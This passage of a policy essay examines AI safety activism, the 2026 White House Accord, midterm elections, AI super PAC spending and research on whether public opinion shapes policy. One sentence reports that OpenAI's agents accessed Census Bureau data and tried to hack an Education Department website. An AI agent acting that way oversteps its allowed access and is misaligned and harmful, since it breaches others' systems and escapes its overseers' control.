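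The results are less reassuring about violence. None of these studies tested an attempted killing, and AI campaigners lack some of the conditions that helped Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab thinks the benefit may be largest in big movements, where people can easily tell the radicals from the moderates. Few people know the AI groups well, and *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) introduces the two best-known protest groups by noting how similar their names are. Simpson and colleagues warn that the effect could reverse if opponents persuade the public that radicals and moderates are one group. After the attack on Altman, some commentators called the suspect a "PauseAI activist", which could have that result.

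OpenAI staff disagreed publicly about whether to make that connection. Chris Lehane, the company's policy chief, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment, objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers", though he softened his complaint after reading Lehane's full remarks. The sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy that the movement as a whole was gaining "visibility and leverage" even as people criticised its fringe.

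The attack didn't noticeably reduce public worry about AI. In September, about as many Americans thought AI was moving too fast as had thought so in February. But people can worry about AI without supporting PauseAI, and a small group could lose members or donors without any national poll showing it. Staying silent would have given such groups little protection. A group the public has never heard of can't easily distance itself from an attacker, and its opponents can then describe it however they like.

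### Did the warnings start the race?

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and OpenAI was started in December 2015. Altman's statements support Transformer's claim that the book partly motivated the company's founding. He recommended it on his blog early in 2015. That May, in an email that later emerged in their legal dispute, he told Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop AI from being developed, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", because he had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but as a co-founder of OpenAI he was in a position to know what influenced that decision.

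A warning about superintelligence can become a reason to build it. A reader may accept Bostrom's arguments that superintelligence is possible, would be enormously powerful, and would be dangerous in careless hands. He then adds two beliefs of his own, that somebody will build it whatever happens and that he would be more careful than the others. These come easily to an ambitious person with money. When several people reason this way and start laboratories, each has more rivals to worry about.

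This doesn't show how much Bostrom's book sped up AI. Google had bought DeepMind before the book came out, and neural networks were already improving quickly. Without the book, someone might have started a company like OpenAI a year or two later, or Google might have faced less competition for longer. But OpenAI later released ChatGPT, which drew a great deal of money and attention into the field, so even a modest influence on OpenAI's founding could have mattered a lot.

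Whatever its size, the effect came through very few people. *Superintelligence* was a bestseller, but nearly all its readers lacked the means to start an AI laboratory. The few who could were investors and executives, the kind of people an inside strategy is meant to persuade. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a decade of donations aimed at elite institutions created a supply of talented people who went to work in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and government. Some of them made the laboratories more careful, though others presumably sped up the laboratories' work. OpenAI's origins are therefore better evidence against persuading powerful people in private than against telling the public.

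Still, campaigners can't address the public without also reaching powerful people. Musk didn't need a briefing from Bostrom, because he could buy *Superintelligence* in a shop. A very cautious author in 2014 might have had good reason to publish only in technical journals, though Yudkowsky's circle had by then been discussing the same ideas openly for well over a decade.

By 2026 that reason mostly no longer applied. Everyone who could pay for a leading AI laboratory already knew what superintelligence was supposed to be, so another book or video would tell them nothing new. The remaining danger is that frightened voters will want their own country to build it first. In September, just under half of Americans thought it highly important for the government to compete with China on AI, far fewer than wanted the government to keep AI under human control.

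## Whether public opinion changes AI policy

By late October 2026 most Americans were worried about AI, but Congress had passed no law to control the most advanced systems. Governments had taken other measures since 2023. Some began with specialists talking to officials, others followed public anger, and several came soon after an alarming event. These causes are hard to separate, because an official may listen to an adviser only once voters are worried.

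### What insiders won

President Biden's October 2023 executive order required companies training the largest models to notify the government and share their safety test results. Specialists had argued for such rules in private, but ChatGPT had also made AI front-page news that year. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump did so on his first day back in office. Few voters had asked for the order, so repealing it did him little political harm.

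Britain's AI Security Institute has lasted longer. A Conservative government set it up in 2023, a Labour government kept it, and in December 2026 it was still testing the newest American models. Transformer credits it with recruiting skilled staff from the leading laboratories and inspiring similar institutes in other countries. But it can't stop companies from releasing models and relies on them for early access, so they have had little reason to fight it.

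The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is legally binding. Transformer credits safety advocates inside regulatory bodies with its requirements for transparency and "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave. France, Germany and Italy tried and failed to replace binding rules for the most capable models with self-regulation. Those rules began to apply in August 2025. Three months later, the European Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months, mainly for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The proposal therefore set back critics of present-day harms more than it did specialists who fear losing control of AI.

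### The Senate vote of July 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Technology companies wanted this provision, and Senator Ted Cruz championed it. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a populist talk show, campaigned against it. So did child-safety groups and many Republican governors, who would have lost power to Washington.

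Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a state that protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, first agreed with Cruz on a five-year version. After her allies objected, she abandoned the deal and proposed removing the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so, with even Cruz in favor. That count exaggerates how strongly senators felt, because nobody gained much by defending the provision once it was certain to fail.

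People who want a popular movement can cite the vote as a case of public pressure beating a rich industry. Leicht counts it as evidence against such a movement. He thinks the pressure worked because it looked spontaneous, and he adds that PauseAI's contribution "paled dramatically" beside Bannon's.

Leicht is right about who mattered, but Bannon's campaign was hardly spontaneous, since he mobilises people for a living. He had an advantage over AI safety groups because Republican senators knew his audience existed and voted in their primaries. The vote is therefore good evidence for working with groups that already have members, and weaker evidence for recruiting a new movement or for avoiding organisation. The opponents also had an easier task than anyone who wants a new law, since they only had to remove a clause. In December 2025 Trump pursued the clause's aim by executive order, telling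 the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump compared the accord to a constitution, according to Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026).

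The accord had no deadlines until December, when the White House published a set for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company must form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company that misses a deadline breaks no law.

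Trump had called fears of AI a hoax 15 days before he signed. Public opinion probably contributed to the change, because the midterm elections were five weeks away and Republican candidates were distancing themselves from him. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) reported that Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, wanted to slow AI development so that the government could catch up. *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) listed AI with tariffs and the Iran war as issues on which Trump was at odds with voters.

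But the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast had barely changed since February, so opinion alone can't explain a reversal in two weeks. Meanwhile, leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown, and the news site Nextgov had reported that OpenAI's agents accessed Census Bureau data and tried to hack an Education Department website.

The companies had their own reasons to sign. Gold (2026) found in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress, which might pass stricter rules. At the White House, Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence in the technology, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Public worry probably made both sides want to show they were acting, but it had less influence on what they agreed to. Robles (2026) reports in *White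 House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

### A bill and two lawsuits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed far more than audits in September 2026, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. An article in Reason magazine argued that the ban would criminalise today's AI. Voters who oppose superintelligence may not want a law this broad, so polls showing opposition to building it don't show majority support for the bill.

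Sanders had met Yudkowsky and Soares seven months earlier. If they influenced the bill, it was through a private conversation with one senator, although he already criticized the technology industry and knew that many voters agreed with him. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. The Democrats' gains make a vote on it more likely, but Trump could veto the ban, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

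Other opponents went to court, where they don't need a majority. According to Claims Journal, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers in San Francisco on 12 November to block further development of the most advanced models. They relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' warnings. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued several of the same companies two months earlier, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Neither case reveals much about public opinion, but both show that executives' public statements can be used as evidence against their companies.

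### AI in the November midterms

Republicans lost badly in November, and AI was probably a minor reason. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that most voters seemed exhausted and exasperated by Trump. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten called the economy the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

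Polls differed on how much AI mattered. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). In an October NBC News poll, 3 percent chose AI data centres as the country's top issue (Reason, *It was a data center election after all*, 2026). But in exit polls, data centres were a major factor for over half of voters (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

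These results can all be true. A voter angry about her electricity bill may name the cost of living as her top issue and still call data centres a major factor when a pollster asks about them. The exit polls measure how many people considered data centres at all, while Buchanan's figure is closer to the number who might have voted differently because of AI.

Local votes had clearer effects. Mills reports that the side opposing data centre development won 40 of 41 ballot contests, losing only in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. In these contests public opinion changed policy directly, though it was mostly opinion about electricity, water and the local environment. The places that held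 these votes may also have been unusually hostile to data centres, since residents seldom organise ballot measures about development they don't object to.

Politicians had begun to change their positions on data centres before anyone voted. The Republican governor of Texas, who lost, and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who won, both became more sceptical of them during the campaign. Rogers proposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres in Michigan. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all promised to be tough on data centres. If both candidates in a race move towards the voters' view, public opinion has changed policy even if it did not affect who won.

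Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had already taken the same position, which could explain the result. Another possibility is that Democrats in harder races were more willing to campaign on the issue.

### What the industry's money bought

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First (not the London pollster of that name) wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts spending by all AI super PACs at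 $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

Leading the Future and Public First had their largest fight in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a friendlier candidate.

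In South Carolina, super PACs linked to the same network backed Senator Darline Graham. Estimates of the AI industry's spending on her range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," defeated her. The spending probably helped Andrews make that attack, but she was also a Democrat in a very good year for Democrats.

The same problem affects most attempts to judge this spending. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats had records that favoured AI. This alone doesn't show that their records hurt them, because if 80 percent of all House Republicans had such records, we would expect about 12 of any 15 losers to have them by chance. Most Republicans in close races who had support from either AI network also lost, including some whom the pro-regulation side had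 backed.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted $74.7 million from the cryptocurrency and AI industries on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. More than $64 million of the losing money, or about 86 percent, was cryptocurrency spending on a single Senate race in Ohio, so the losing total mostly reflects one defeat for the cryptocurrency industry rather than the AI industry.

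Still, some AI industry leaders noticed the hostility. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### When governments follow the public

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined whether public opinion affects US policy in general. It used 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government made each change within four years. On its own, support among people with average incomes predicted adoption well, with a coefficient of 0.64, but the coefficient fell to 0.03 when the analysis included the views of affluent people and the positions of interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens had almost no independent influence.

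Critics of Gilens and Page replied that middle-class and rich Americans usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent. That is much less lopsided than Gilens and Page's coefficients suggest, although it doesn't prove that politicians were listening to either group.

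For AI, conflict between the public and organised companies matters more than conflict between income groups. Gilens and Page found that interest groups had substantial influence. They also found a strong bias towards the status quo. Even when about 80 percent of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43 percent of the time.

The public is more likely to get the policy it wants when an issue attracts attention. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, compared opinion with state law on 39 policies. The law matched the majority's view only about half the time, but more often on prominent issues. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) gives a reason. On technical questions that voters ignore, politicians rely on companies' expertise and have little to gain by opposing those companies. When voters start paying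 attention, that expertise gives companies less influence.

### Why 86 percent may not be enough

In September, 86 percent of Americans favoured independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. Suppose a member of Congress has to vote on such standards, 250,000 people vote in her district, and everyone who doesn't favour the standards opposes them. Suppose also that 1 percent of voters (Buchanan's figure for AI), or 2,500 people, will choose between her and her opponent on this issue alone. If they divide as the public does, she gets 2,150 of their votes by supporting the standards and 350 by opposing them, a difference of 1,800.

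In general, the votes she gains by taking the popular side are

*N* × *s* × (2*p* − 1),

where *N* is the number of voters, *s* the share who vote on the issue and *p* the share of those voters who support the policy.

Now suppose the industry will advertise against her if she supports the standards, and she will lose 1 percent of all voters, or 2,500 votes, as a result. She then does better by opposing the standards, even though six in seven of her constituents want them.

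| Support for the policy | Share who vote on it | Votes gained by supporting it | Enough to outweigh the advertisements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 1% | 1,800 | No |
| 96% | 1% | 2,300 | No |
| 86% | 2% | 3,600 | Yes |
| 86% | 3% | 5,400 | Yes |

Doubling the share of people who vote on the issue would be enough to change policy, but even near-unanimous support wouldn't be at the current level of attention. A campaign that gets a few existing supporters to care more therefore achieves more than one that persuades the remaining 14 percent.

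The example leaves out several factors. If she usually wins by 40,000 votes, she can ignore the voters and the advertisements. The voters who care most about AI may want fewer data centres and not notice how she votes on safety standards. The advertisements may also work less well than she fears. After South Carolina, a candidate might worry that the industry's support would lose her votes, which would remove the main reason to oppose the standards.

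### Where opinion works differently

MIRI's proposed worldwide halt would need the agreement of governments that respond differently to their citizens. A British prime minister with a parliamentary majority can pass a law much more easily than an American president, but can also delay one. Labour promised in 2024 to regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill to do so by the end of 2025. Meanwhile, in a survey that Transformer cites, the share of British people who said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62 percent in 2023 to 72 percent.

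In the EU, voters can't remove the Commission, which proposes laws, and national governments negotiate over its proposals. A campaigner has to influence officials in Brussels, members of the European Parliament and several national governments at once, which favours organisations with permanent staff. Swiss citizens can bypass their politicians by collecting 100,000 signatures, which forces a national vote on a constitutional amendment.

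Chinese leaders face no competitive elections, but officials watch for discontent. In a field experiment published in 2016, Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help to more than 2,000 county governments. Officials were more likely to reply when the writer hinted at collective action or threatened to complain to their superiors. That gives Chinese citizens some influence over local problems such as lost jobs. They have much less over national AI strategy, and the authorities would probably not tolerate an independent movement to stop it.
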